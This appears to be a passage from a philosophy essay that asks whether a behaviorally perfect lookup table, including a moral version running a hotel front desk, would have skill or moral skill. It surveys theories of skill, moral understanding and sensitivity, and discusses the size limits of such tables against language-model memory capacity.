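Stanley and Williamson give a more definite condition in *Skill*. They hold that to be skilled at something is to be disposed to form the knowledge suitable for guiding it. A cricket batsman may face a ball that travels at 160 kilometers per hour and changes direction when it bounces. Advanced players read the movement of the bowler's arm before the ball leaves the hand, so they know where it is going sooner than novices do. This knowledge is specific to the moment. A good conversationalist knows at one point that she should speak and at another that she should stop, though she may not know a general rule for when to do either.

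This theory explains why better results don't always mean more skill. Suppose two people lift weights with the same technique, but one can lift 100 pounds and the other 150. They differ in strength, but Stanley and Williamson think they are equally skilled, because each knows as much as the other about how to grip the bar and when to use full force. The same may be true of two runners who run a mile in five and six minutes. These cases count against identifying skill with success, even in sport. The lookup table relies on an enormous memory, which is also more like strength than technique.

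Having an entry for every situation does not show that the table knows what to say, because storing information is not enough for knowing it. A defender could argue that the table has plenty of knowledge, since Stanley and Williamson allow that skill at chess can include remembered openings and that knowledge can guide action automatically, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob without thinking about it. But a player who remembers an opening knows some chess, which is not true of a book that lists the opening.

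If Block is right that the machine has no thoughts, it has no knowledge either, and so no skill on this theory. McDermott, who would credit some tables with beliefs, could argue that they have knowledge and skill as well. On either view, skill depends on having a mind, so this theory doesn't support the idea that the table is skilled but mindless.

Other philosophers doubt that skill is a disposition to gain knowledge. Riley (2017), in *What skill is not*, objects that skill is subject to the will. A retired safecracker might be disposed never to crack another safe, or even to find out what he would need to know to open one, and still be skilled. Pavese adds that perception is arguably a disposition to gain knowledge too, but people don't learn to see the way they learn archery. She also points out that such a disposition shows itself in states of knowledge, whereas skill shows itself in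 actions the agent controls.

Pavese and Beddor, in *Skills as Knowledge*, therefore identify skills with knowledge. They argue that an agent's knowledge of the means to an end guides both skillful and intentional action. Pavese gives the example of the seventeenth-century painter Artemisia Gentileschi. To control her work, Gentileschi had to know as she painted which means would achieve which ends, so she had to know how to paint before she began. Her training, from her father and at an academy, involved imitation, practice and spoken criticism. Pavese argues that some of this learning consists in testing and revising beliefs, so a skill must include factual knowledge that such learning can revise.

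The table lacks skill on the theory that skill is a standing body of knowledge, too, even though it consists almost entirely of stored information. That information is about what to print. The table's reply to the son may mention that the news will make his mother grieve, but the machine doesn't choose the reply as a means of sparing her grief. It has no goals, and it selects the reply only because the preceding remarks match an entry.

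### Control

Both accounts may leave out how a skilled agent manages a performance while it is going on. Fridland, in *They've lost control*, makes this complaint against Jason Stanley and Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that reasons guide truly expert action. She argues that both reduce control to a passive, automatic process. Her own account distinguishes strategic control, automatic attention that selects what matters to the task, and motor control. *How to be Skilful* summarizes her central idea as how skilled people marshal mental and bodily resources to keep a performance running smoothly and appropriately. Philosophers define control differently, but according to Pavese they agree that it requires at least the ability to refrain from an action, stop it or adjust it as it develops.

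Outwardly, the table's advice adjusts very well. If the son writes back that his mother has just asked outright whether her husband is dead, the next reply takes account of it. A pianist who recovers from a wrong note adjusts by hearing what has happened and changing what she plays next. The lookup table works more like a player piano with a separate paper roll for every possible mishap and a mechanism that inserts the matching one. Listeners would hear the same recovery, although the piano had not kept track of the music.

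Damage to the store would reveal the machine's lack of control. Suppose a fault changed one entry from "don't lie to her" to "do lie to her". The machine would print the altered advice, because it has no standard against which to check its entries. A counsellor who misspoke in the same way could notice that her words didn't fit what she meant. So even if the undamaged table never gives bad advice, its good advice doesn't depend on any monitoring, which is why a theory like Fridland's should deny it skill.

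### Whose competence explains the success?

The table's defender can also draw on Ernest Sosa's influential account of competence, which he developed in his work on knowledge. Ohlhorst explains in *Virtues for AI* that a competence, on this account, is a disposition to succeed when one tries. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it comes from her competence. It is apt if it hits the target because it is adroit. Sosa imagined a well-aimed arrow that one gust blows off course and another blows back. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because the archer owes her success to the second gust.

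The table's replies are always accurate. They also come from a capacity of the table itself, since Block accepted that his machine, unlike a two-way radio, has a capacity to respond. No luck intervenes between the question and the reply. Sosa's account doesn't require understanding or a history of learning, so it seems to allow a mindless thing to have a competence. But it does refer to trying, and someone who takes this literally can deny that the table has any competence, since a machine without thoughts doesn't try to do anything.

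A second difficulty is that the search explains why the machine prints a particular entry, but not why that entry is good advice. Explaining that requires mentioning the counsellor who wrote it. Credit for the advice then belongs to the counsellor, as credit for Jones's chess moves belongs to the grandmasters he copied.

If we imagine that the table arose by accident, there is no counsellor to credit, but the credit doesn't obviously pass to the machine, because only chance explains why its entries are good. The defender may object that prodigies also owe their gifts to chance and deserve credit for what they do with them. But a prodigy needs luck only once, since her gift then explains her many successes, whereas the accidental table needed luck with every entry and has no general ability that accounts for them all. This is a good reason to treat the cases differently, but it assumes that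 a competence must be more general than a list of correct responses. The definition that Ohlhorst reports doesn't mention that requirement, so Sosa's account leaves the verdict open.

### Learning, reasons and self-correction

Philosophers who model virtue on skill require more for skill than Sosa does. Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), argues that the skills that virtue resembles involve a need to learn and a drive to aspire. A learner starts by copying a teacher, but has to work out what matters in the teacher's example, or she will copy the teacher's mannerisms too. Teachers help by giving reasons, and someone who has mastered the skill can also give reasons. Annas contrasts such skill with routine, such as driving home by the same road every day.

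In *The Skillfulness of Virtue* (2018), Matt Stichter draws on psychological research into self-regulation. People become skilled by setting goals, practicing what they do badly and using feedback to correct themselves. He puts less weight than Annas on being able to explain what one does, because experts often can't say how they do it.

The table can give reasons in the sense that it prints some when the son asks. But its advice and its explanation are separate entries, which agree only because whoever wrote the table made them agree. If someone replaced only the advice with its opposite, the machine would still print a defence of the original advice. A counsellor's advice and reasons normally come from the same understanding, so if she learned that the mother could retain the news after all, she would change both. Annas's requirement counts against the table if it concerns this shared source,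 but not if it concerns only the ability to produce a suitable explanation.

The table's lack of understanding is a stronger reason to deny it skill than its failure to learn, which may not matter. Annas and Stichter describe how human beings, who start out making mistakes, become skilled. A behaviorally flawless table has no mistakes to correct and already has a reply for every change of circumstance, so it would gain nothing from practice. A critic could answer that a skilled agent must be *able* to learn, even if it never needs to. But if a prodigy can be skilled without having learned, a history of learning isn't essential, and it would be odd to deny an agent skill only because it had no room for improvement.

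### Reliabilist and responsibilist virtues

Ohlhorst distinguishes reliabilist from responsibilist virtues. Reliabilist virtues are dispositions that dependably deliver something good, such as true beliefs or hits on a target, while responsibilist virtues are dispositions whose acquisition or use is governed by good motivation. Sosa's competences are reliabilist, and so is Julia Driver's account of moral virtue, in which the only test is whether a trait produces good outcomes. Ohlhorst classes Annas and Stichter as responsibilists. Sosa also accepts responsibilist virtues, but as aids to reliabilist ones. Curiosity, for example, may lead someone up a mountain from which they can see more.

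Reliabilist virtues don't require a mind. Sharpness is a practical virtue in a knife because it helps the knife cut well, and Ohlhorst compares the virtues of some AI systems to those of a knife rather than a knight. He thinks a program that strictly follows fixed rules may have reliabilist virtue, and perhaps even competence in Sosa's sense, but lacks an agent's capacity to make decisions. Someone with responsibilist virtue who learns a new rule weighs it against other considerations, and may later develop rules of her own. A lookup table is even less flexible than a rule-following program, but it is perfectly dependable, so it should have at least the knife's sort of virtue.

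The theories of Ryle, Fridland, and Stanley and Williamson fall between the two sides. They require judgment, control or knowledge, which a knife doesn't have, but not good motives, so a poisoner could meet all their conditions. Moral skill plausibly belongs there too. It requires the agent's own ability to judge well, while acting for moral reasons requires something further.

A defender may still insist that "skill" just means dependable success. By that definition the table is skilled, but a sharp knife is also skilled at cutting, and the stronger of the two weightlifters is more skilled than the other. Most people would more naturally say that the knife is good at cutting and the cook has the skill. The verdicts below are inferred from the theorists' conditions, with varying degrees of confidence, and are not the theorists' own statements about Block's machine.

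| Theory | What skill requires | Verdict on the lookup table (inferred in every case) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure reliabilism | Dependably good results | Skilled |
| Aristotle on crafts | The maker's own knowledge of the craft | Not skilled |
| Ryle, if skill is a pure disposition | Doing well in indefinitely many circumstances | Skilled, though he would not have wanted this result |
| Ryle, as Bäckström and Gustafsson read him | A capacity for judgment, about which questions of learning make sense | Not skilled |
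| Stanley and Williamson | A disposition to form knowledge that guides action | Not skilled, if the table knows nothing |
| Pavese and Beddor | Knowledge of the means to an end | Not skilled, if the table knows nothing |
| Fridland | Control of the performance as it unfolds | Not skilled |
| Sosa | Success that manifests the agent's own competence | Open: depends on trying and on what explains the success |
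| Annas | Learning, aspiration and the ability to give reasons | Not skilled, if reasons must come from understanding |
| Stichter | Self-regulation through goals, practice and feedback | Not skilled, unless a flawless agent needs no self-regulation |

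## What would a perfect moral lookup table lack?

A moral lookup table has to act as well as talk, so it is easiest to picture as a version of Block's robot that stores the morally right response to every situation. Its cameras and microphones turn everything that has happened so far into a long code, and the robot looks up the response stored for that code.

### A promise at a hotel desk

Suppose such a robot runs the front desk of a small hotel. A guest called Leonard leaves his car keys there at six, and the robot promises to hand them back whenever he asks. Leonard relies on what it says, which is enough for this example even if some people doubt that a machine can promise anything. The store has an entry for every way the evening could go, including these four.

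| What happens after the promise | Stored response |
|---|---|
| Leonard comes down at nine and asks for his keys. | Hand them over. |
| Leonard comes down at nine after six whiskies in the bar and asks for his keys. | Keep the keys, offer to call a taxi and tell him he can have them in the morning. |
| Leonard comes down at nine after six whiskies and asks the robot to give the keys to his wife, who has drunk only water. | Hand them to his wife. |
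| Leonard comes down at nine in a green tie and asks for his keys. | Hand them over. |

A good hotel clerk would break the promise after the six whiskies because Leonard might kill someone on the road. The robot breaks it too, and it can defend the decision. If Leonard complains that a promise is a promise, another entry in the table makes the robot reply that it is sorry to go back on its word, but he could hurt somebody.

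The robot's search procedure treats the whiskies the same way as the tie. A green tie changes the code from the cameras, so the robot goes to a different row, which happens to contain the same response as the row for an ordinary evening. The whiskies also change the code, but this time the new row contains a different response. To discover that drink matters to driving and ties don't, someone would have to compare the responses in many rows, which the robot never does.

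The argument against crediting the table with moral skill runs as follows.

1. A moral lookup table is possible, and it would be behaviorally flawless in moral matters.
2. It would select its responses only by matching its inputs against stored entries.
3. A system that selects its responses only in this way does not judge what to do in light of the considerations that make a response right.
4. Moral skill requires an ability to judge in light of those considerations, and the ability must be the agent's own.
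5. Therefore, the table would have no moral skill.
6. Therefore, flawless moral behavior is not sufficient for moral skill.

Block relied largely on his readers' agreement that his machine was unintelligent. This version includes reasons for its conclusion, so a defender of the table has more to dispute. Those who think skill is just dependable success will reject the fourth premise, and those who think the robot does respond to Leonard's drinking will reject the third.

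### Moral worth

Philosophers raise a similar issue about people when they discuss moral worth, the credit someone deserves for doing the right thing. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, describes a man who refrains from telling a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. He does the right thing but deserves no moral credit for it. Nomy Arpaly would say this is because his reason for keeping quiet has nothing to do with what is wrong with the joke. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, quotes her view that a praiseworthy agent's reasons are "identical to the reasons for which the action is right". Julia Markovits defends a similar account.

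Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. She thinks Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim as a person, although he would never call this a moral reason. Her condition therefore seems easier for a machine to meet than Semler's, which requires moral agents to recognize moral reasons *as* moral reasons. A machine could meet Arpaly's condition without having any thoughts about morality as such. But the table doesn't meet it either, because the match between a code and a row explains why the robot kept the keys but is not a reason for keeping them.

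However, moral worth is too high a standard for moral skill. A woman who advises callers on a telephone helpline only for the wages may deserve no moral credit for helping them, but the facts of each caller's life still determine her advice. Moral skill requires only that such facts guide her recommendations, whatever her motive for taking the job.

### Moral understanding

Alison Hills's account of moral understanding comes closer to what skill requires. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, uses Hills's list of six abilities. On this account, if the hotel clerk understands why Leonard shouldn't have his keys, she can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. If she learns that he is drunk, she can conclude that he shouldn't drive, and if she is told that he shouldn't drive, she can correctly explain why. She can also do both in similar cases, such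 as when a guest has just taken a strong sleeping pill.

The robot would pass any test of these abilities, because its lookup table contains every explanation and conclusion a tester could ask for. But Hills describes someone who draws a conclusion *from* information, whereas the robot looks up one that is already written down. Semler imagines a person who recognizes moral reasons, weighs them and acts accordingly, perhaps by following a rulebook, without understanding them. The table does even less than this person, because it doesn't weigh reasons at all.

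Paulina Sliwa objects that Hills confuses understanding with the ability to articulate it. According to Sliwa, moral understanding is knowing right from wrong, and people can know that something is wrong without being able to say why. This is a good defense of inarticulate people, but it gives no reason to credit the table with moral understanding. The table's answers are perfectly articulate, but it knows nothing unless McDermott is right about its beliefs.

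### Moral sensitivity

The clerk has to notice that Leonard's drinking matters before she can reason from it to a decision about his keys. Graff (2024) calls this ability moral sensitivity. Drawing on John McDowell, Martha Nussbaum and other philosophers influenced by Aristotle, he describes it as a practical skill of recognizing which features of a situation are morally relevant, and how. His example is a healthcare robot that has to decide whether to alert a patient's family. The right answer depends on whether the patient seems capable of rational decisions and whether his relatives are overbearing, among other things.

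McDowell held that no set of rules could replace this skill, because however subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would eventually seem wrong in some case. Nussbaum adds that some morally relevant features are unique, such as the history that two friends share, so a general rule could not cover them. Graff uses these points against machines that follow programmed rules. His objection to machines that learn from examples is that they may draw the wrong lessons, because they don't share the human way of life that helps people see what a moral example is meant to teach. He concludes that foreseeable machines could be reliably moral only in limited areas of public life, where sensitivity matters less.

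Neither argument works against the moral lookup table. It contains no general rules, so it can't fail on a case that such rules don't cover. It has separate rows for two friends' shared history, at least as far as the robot's senses can register it. The table also doesn't generalize from examples, so it can't generalize badly. It therefore gives every response that a morally sensitive person would give, without being morally sensitive.

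The table lacks what McDowell called "a sort of perceptual capacity", the ability to see a feature of a situation as calling for something. Semler makes a similar point about a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids bumping into people. The vacuum cleaner is sensitive to something morally important, but only by accident, since it would avoid a chair in the same way. The hotel robot behaves far better than this, but the whiskies have no more significance for its search than the tie.

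### Is it enough that the output changes with the facts?

A defender of the table can reply that the robot responds to danger. It keeps Leonard's keys when he is drunk and would hand them over if he were sober. The robot changes its response whenever a change in the morally relevant facts calls for it, and changes that don't matter do not affect its response. This is not a coincidence, at least on the night, because the drinking causes the refusal. Leonard sways, the cameras register it, and the altered code leads the robot to a different row of the table.

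Several accounts of responsiveness seem to require little more. Semler requires a moral agent to have "regulative control", which includes that it would act differently if different reasons were salient. Graff says that a morally competent system must do the right thing in situations it has not actually met, and must show signs that it succeeds through reliable capacities rather than luck. He leaves open whether such capacities could consist in processing information without moral understanding. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in their theory of moral responsibility, ask how the mechanism behind an action would have reacted to other reasons, although they also require the mechanism to be the agent's own.

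The defender can add that people look no more responsive than the robot when someone examines them closely enough. A neuroscientist watching individual cells in the clerk's brain would see them fire because other cells had fired, and would not see the danger outweighing the promise. If the clerk counts as responding to danger because of how her brain works as a whole, perhaps the robot should too.

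The defender is right that, in some sense, the robot responds to danger, but it would respond just as reliably if engineers replaced its store with a radio link to a wise clerk in another town. As with Block's two-way radio, the credit would then go to the person at the other end. So the defender also has to require that the right responses come from the machine's own workings.

If the robot's workings are only the search procedure, they have no tendency to produce right actions, because the same procedure would run a table of cruel responses just as well. If they also include the table, they do have that tendency, but a separate entry accounts for each right response. One row makes the robot refuse a guest who has drunk whisky, and another makes it refuse a guest who has drunk gin. The clerk refuses both because she cares about safety and knows that drink slows people's reactions. The same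 concern would make her worry about a guest who hadn't slept for two days. Nothing inside the robot guides its responses in all three cases the way this concern guides hers.

This is the best reason for accepting the third premise. A consideration guides someone's judgment when it can affect that judgment in similar ways across many situations, and no consideration does this in the table. The defender may answer that people are less unified than this suggests, since the clerk might have learned one habit for whisky and another for gin without connecting them. That is true, so responsiveness comes in degrees. But if she had a separate, unconnected habit for every guest and every evening, it would be hard to say that she was responding to danger.

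### Do these objections rule out all machines?

Some philosophers think that no machine could respond to moral reasons, even if it worked out its own answers. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) raised two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that no set of rules can capture moral judgment, so nobody could program a weapon to exercise it. The second is that even if such weapons made decisions as good as a human soldier's, deploying them would be wrong because they could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. They compared this to deploying a sociopathic soldier, which would make people uneasy even if he behaved well. They accepted that a large enough moral advantage, such as fewer mistakes, could outweigh the second objection.

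Semler replies that if the objection is that rules can't capture morality, the problem lies in how people program machines, and a machine might deliberate without a rulebook. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the argument about reasons as unsound. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) defends the weapons by comparing them with ordinary soldiers, who are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons, and argues that weapons incapable of acting for the wrong reasons are morally preferable. That may be a good argument for choosing the weapon, but it doesn't show that the weapon has any skill, since a landmine can't act for the wrong reasons either.

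Véliz's objection applies to every machine that cannot feel. She imagines "moral zombies", which act exactly as human moral agents do but have no experiences. They donate to charity and protect vulnerable people without feeling pleasure, guilt or sympathy. Suppose someone asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to that reason if it has never felt pain. She concludes that moral zombies make no sense as moral agents, because beings that cannot feel cannot value anything and so cannot act for moral reasons.

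If Véliz is right, the table has a deeper problem than how it produces answers. A moral zombie is a physical duplicate of a person, so it works out its answers just as a person does, but on her view it still does not act for moral reasons. Someone who accepts that view can deny that the table acts for moral reasons without using the lookup-table argument.

Véliz considers the reply that acting like a moral agent in every respect is enough to be one. She answers that engineers may never build a machine that does so, because instructions are only proxies for moral reasons. For example, a program that avoids making people cry would get childhood vaccinations wrong. But by hypothesis, neither a moral zombie nor a moral lookup table makes such mistakes. Her more important worry is that blaming algorithms would let the people who design and use them escape responsibility. That is a good reason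 to be careful about calling algorithms moral agents, but it doesn't show that they could never be.

Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, knows this was wrong, can explain why and offers to compensate the victim. Semler sees no clear reason why the zombie's lack of feeling should stop people from holding it responsible. People often understand wrongs they have never experienced. Someone who has never been betrayed by a friend can still understand disloyalty well enough to avoid it, and people know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what its suffering is like. Semler admits that the people in these examples are all conscious, so they cannot prove that a being with no experiences at all could understand morality. But the dispute is mainly about moral agency and responsibility. A machine might judge accurately what will hurt people, and so have some moral skill,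 without being a fit target for blame.

Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition have also argued that robots cannot be virtuous, because virtue requires a settled character, acting for the right reasons, and the practical wisdom to see what to do in particular circumstances. Some limit this conclusion to present and near-future machines. Semler allows that AI could in principle have moral agency but finds only minimal moral competence in existing systems. Semler's evidence about language models comes mostly from 2022 to 2024, and newer models have since overtaken the ones discussed.

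| Argument | What the machines lack | Which machines it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Purves and colleagues | The ability to act for the right reasons | Autonomous weapons, however good their decisions |
| Véliz | Feeling, and therefore values and moral understanding | Every machine that cannot feel |
| Graff | Full moral sensitivity | Foreseeable machines that follow rules or learn from examples |
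| Semler | Responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding | Existing systems, but not machines in principle |
| The lookup-table argument | Judgment guided by the relevant considerations | Machines that only retrieve their responses |

### Whose judgment is it?

The fourth premise also requires a skilled agent's judgment to be its own. When the robot keeps Leonard's keys, the good judgment seems to belong to whoever wrote the entry. But Block allowed that a designed machine's intelligence can be its own. He discounted a performance only "to the degree that" it echoes another system's intelligence, as Jones's borrowed chess moves do, so a system can be partly an echo.

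MedEthEx, an early medical ethics program that Semler discusses, falls between the two extremes. A biomedical ethicist trained it on cases with clear answers, estimating how strongly each case involved the duties to respect autonomy, avoid harm and do good. The program drew principles from these cases that it could apply to new ones. Nobody had written down its answers to the new cases, so it relied less on repeating people's answers than the table does. But it couldn't notice that a patient was frightened. A person had to pick out what mattered and enter it in the right form, so much of the moral sensitivity was human.

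Today's language models raise a harder problem, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing, including moral arguments and advice. Many developers then also train them using human ratings. People rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the first model toward answers the second scores highly. Semler argues that a model trained this way tracks human judgments, which are at best an imperfect guide to what makes an answer right. If people had ranked sexist answers highly, the model would give sexist answers.

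Many children would also tell sexist jokes if their parents had always laughed at such jokes. Semler accepts that children may learn morality partly through praise and scolding, but points out that they later become able to reflect and reason critically about moral principles. Semler doubts that models trained on patterns and ratings can acquire this ability. If Semler is right, the problem is that the training fails to develop that ability, not that it used human judgments.

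It also matters what the model responds to after training. When someone describes a new case, no rater is there to say which answer is best, so the model's answer has to depend on something in the description. That might be the fact that a mother will grieve, or a turn of phrase that tends to go with answers people like. Training on ratings could have taught the model to attend to either. If the mother's grief guides the advice, the model isn't just repeating its raters' judgments, even though it was trained on their approval, just as the helpline adviser's judgment is her own even though someone else pays her wages.

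A person who relies on moral testimony is a useful comparison. Suppose a man phones his sister before every difficult decision and always does what she says. She is wise, so he acts well, and he may even know that he is doing the right thing. But Hills would say that he doesn't understand why it is right, and most people would credit his sister with the good judgment. He still contributes more than the table does. He had the sense to ask her rather than someone less wise, he can tell which decisions are difficult, and he has to understand her advice to follow it. If he also asks for her reasons, he may gradually learn to decide without her, and then the judgment will be his own even though she taught him.

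Calling a model an echo counts against its moral skill only to the extent that the model repeats verdicts people have already reached about the case it is given. Human moral writing contains many such verdicts, and a model that only stored them would be a moral lookup table with gaps. But this writing also contains reasons, objections and examples, from which people learn to judge for themselves. We therefore can't tell, just from the fact that a model was trained on it, whether the model has stored verdicts or learned to judge.

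Véliz also argues that a moral zombie's goals are not its own, because it cannot feel approval of them. Owning one's goals may matter for autonomy and responsibility, but moral skill doesn't obviously require it. The helpline adviser can use her own judgment in serving her employer's goals, even if she doesn't care about them.

The fact that the table's answers are borrowed can't fully explain what it lacks. A table that arose by accident would copy nobody, yet it would still keep a drunk guest's keys only because it contained an entry for that situation. Its failure to respond to moral considerations is therefore a more basic problem than borrowing.

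### How the moral case differs from Block's

Motives matter in ethics in a way they don't in Block's argument about intelligence. A chess move is just as clever if the player makes it out of spite, but people think less of a nephew's kindness when they learn he wants an inheritance. This makes it easier to deny that the table is virtuous than to deny that it is intelligent. But it does little to strengthen the argument that the table lacks moral skill, since people can use moral skill for selfish reasons.

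A perfect moral lookup table is harder to imagine than Block's table because people disagree about ethics. Block's programmers needed only sensible replies, and people who disagree about politics can still agree that a remark is sensible, but a moral table needs right answers, and people disagree about abortion, euthanasia and eating meat. Graff faces the same difficulty and assumes, for the sake of argument, that people share enough intuitions about which options are acceptable. Someone making the lookup-table argument can assume this too, or keep to cases like Leonard's keys, where few people would disagree.

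But disagreement also supports the view that moral skill is more than getting the right answer. Suppose two doctors on a hospital ethics committee disagree about whether they must continue treating a patient. One of them must be wrong, but their colleagues may admire the judgment of both, because each has seen what is at stake and weighed it fairly. If, when the answer is disputed, people judge skill partly by how someone reaches a view, it would be odd for this to stop mattering when everyone agrees the answer is right.

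The table's defender has a stronger argument from the value of good outcomes, but it gives us a reason to value what the table does, not to credit it with moral skill. If the robot keeps a drunk driver off the road, a child on a bicycle is equally safe whether the robot exercised judgment or looked up the response. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter in ethics may see no reason to care whether the table has moral skill. But people can value a speed bump for its outcomes too, without crediting it with any skill.

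## Does it matter that such a table could never be built?

The hotel robot needs a stored response for every way an evening could go, and Block's machine needs a reply to everything a judge could type in an hour. Neither table would fit in the universe. Their size doesn't save the view that moral skill is nothing more than giving right answers, though a defender of well-behaved machines may say it makes the lookup-table objection irrelevant to machines that people can build. The size does affect how much we can infer from a real machine's right answers about how it works.

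### How fast the table grows

Block used the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences. He supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's test would use about 100 sentences. If any sensible sentence can follow any other, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Each extra sentence multiplies the size of the table by 10¹⁵, a kind of growth that computer scientists call combinatorial explosion.

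Block suggested reducing the storage needed by restricting the test to Basic English, which has only 850 words, and by using the tree-searching version of his machine, which avoids storing the same opening many times. But he admitted that these measures only postpone the combinatorial explosion, because the machine is designed to use memory in place of intelligence.

McDermott shows that limiting what the judge can type still leaves the table far too large to build. He allows the judge at most 85 words at a time, nearly all from a list of the 10,000 most common, and estimates that this still permits about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ remarks in a single turn. For a conversation of roughly 50 exchanges, the tree of possible conversations would have more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ nodes. He also warns that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". To shrink the table to a practical size, programmers would have to work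 out how people follow a topic or use what they know, which is serious research in artificial intelligence. The resulting program would no longer be a lookup table, so Block's verdict on the table would not automatically apply to it.

### A moral table and a model's memory

A smaller example lets us compare the size of a moral table with a real computer's memory. Suppose a hotel clerk has to decide whether to give a guest his car keys, and yes-or-no features completely describe the situation, such as whether the guest has been drinking, has slept, or is wearing a green tie. The table needs a row for each combination of features, so two features require four rows, three require eight, and *n* require 2ⁿ. To keep the table as small as possible, let each row contain a single bit, 1 for "hand over the keys" and 0 for "keep them". The rows are in a fixed order, so the table doesn't need to store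 a description of each situation.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a language model can store by training small GPT-2-style models on random sequences. These sequences contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. As the researchers added data, the amount each model memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets). If that rate held for a model with a trillion parameters, it could store about 3.6 × 10¹² bits. That is enough for a table for 41 features, which needs about 2.2 × 10¹² bits, but not for one for 42 features, which needs about 4.4 × 10¹².

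This is a long extrapolation, because the models in that experiment had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. The figure also varies with the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier research, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 with random labels. But these differences hardly affect the example. At 4 bits per parameter the limit is still 41 features, and at 0.78 it is 39.

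With 60 features, the table would fill about 320,000 such models. A short rule could do the same job in far less space. If the clerk should keep the keys whenever any feature is a sign that the guest is unfit to drive, the rule only has to mark which of the 60 features are such signs, which takes 60 bits and a brief instruction. A rule that weighed the features against each other might use 480 bits, eight for each weight. Adding a 61st feature would double the size of the table but add only one bit to the first rule and eight to the second.

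The saving depends on a pattern in the right answers. If a coin toss had settled the verdict for each combination, no short rule would reproduce all the verdicts. Philosophers who follow McDowell deny that any set of rules captures morality, so they may doubt that a short rule exists for real moral decisions. But a good clerk makes those decisions, and her brain has no room for a separate entry for every possible evening. Her method must therefore be compact, even if nobody could write it down as a set of rules.

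### Why logical possibility is enough for Block

Block replied to the objection from size that his machine only had to be logically possible. This is a good reply to a constitutive claim, which is about what something is, because one possible exception refutes it. An evidential claim, which is about what would be a good sign of something, can survive such an exception. For example, a tree could grow old in a steady climate without forming growth rings, so a tree's age doesn't consist in its rings, but rings are still good evidence of age. The behaviorist Block had in mind made a constitutive claim, that intelligence *is* the capacity to respond sensibly, which a merely possible machine can refute.

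Nobody needs to know what the table would contain, either. Pruss (2024) imagines a woman called Alice and supposes that there is a fact about how she would answer each question, given the conversation so far. If so, a finite list of her answers is possible for a test of limited length, although nobody could discover or store them all.

A behaviorist might fall back on the claim that the link between intelligence and sensible replies is a law of psychology. Block answered that his machine would break only laws of physics, such as those that limit how much information fits into a given space. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, human psychology might still be the same. Similarly, people with minds exactly like ours could live in a world with room for the table. The laws of human psychology would be the same there as here, but the supposed law linking intelligence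 to sensible replies would be false.

The same defense works for the argument that a moral lookup table would lack moral skill, because its first premise says only that such a table is possible. If the rest of the argument is sound, flawless behavior does not guarantee moral skill. But someone choosing an AI adviser wants to know whether its good record is likely to come from skill, not whether skill is guaranteed in every possible world, and that likelihood depends heavily on which machines could actually be built.

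### Could the definition rule out exponential search?

Daniel Dennett proposed a way to save the behaviorist definition of intelligence when he responded to an early version of Block's paper at a 1978 conference. He amended the definition so that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, had said that avoiding this explosion was the task of intelligence. The amendment seems to exclude the lookup table without requiring a machine to resemble a human.

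Block pointed out that anyone who accepts the amendment has already accepted psychologism, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the machine. He also argued that "averts" is ambiguous. A chess player who thinks ahead faces an explosion too, because each further move multiplies the positions she has to consider. She copes by stopping after a few moves, which postpones the explosion for long enough but doesn't avoid it. If the definition requires only postponement, a slimmed-down version of Block's machine might count as intelligent. If it requires avoidance, people might not count, because human thought may also only postpone the explosion. Someone who amended the definition of moral skill in the same way would face the same choice.

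Block also thought the amendment was ad hoc, and that other unintelligent machines would satisfy it. He imagined a computer that predicts what a person will type by calculating the path of every particle in her body. It could keep going for years without a combinatorial explosion, but Block thought it was arguably not intelligent, because it would be calculating trajectories rather than thinking about the question. This example is much less convincing than the table. According to Shieber, Block told him in 2002 that a similar claim in the same passage, about a robot that simulates a person's psychology, "goes too far".

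Shieber's own version of the amendment avoids part of the dilemma. He says that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This is only a sufficient condition, so it doesn't imply that people who fail to meet it are unintelligent. He also denies that the condition is ad hoc, because it states precisely that the machine must not have memorized its replies. It is still a condition on the machine's insides, as Block said, but Shieber argues that a conversation can show whether a machine meets it.

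### How long could a memorizing machine keep talking?

Shieber agrees with Block that, in principle, passing the Turing test does not logically imply intelligence. He replaces logical proof with an idea from computer science called an interactive proof, in which enough questions can make the chance of a mistake as small as the questioner likes. Suppose a judge draws questions at random from everything anyone could ask, and a machine answers three quarters of them sensibly. The machine could have been lucky, and be unable to answer even half of all possible questions. The chance of such luck is at most about 1 in 500 with 100 questions, and about 1 in 10²⁷ with 1,000. A good result therefore shows that the machine can also answer a huge number of questions that nobody asked it, and a machine that relied on memory would need entries for all of those.

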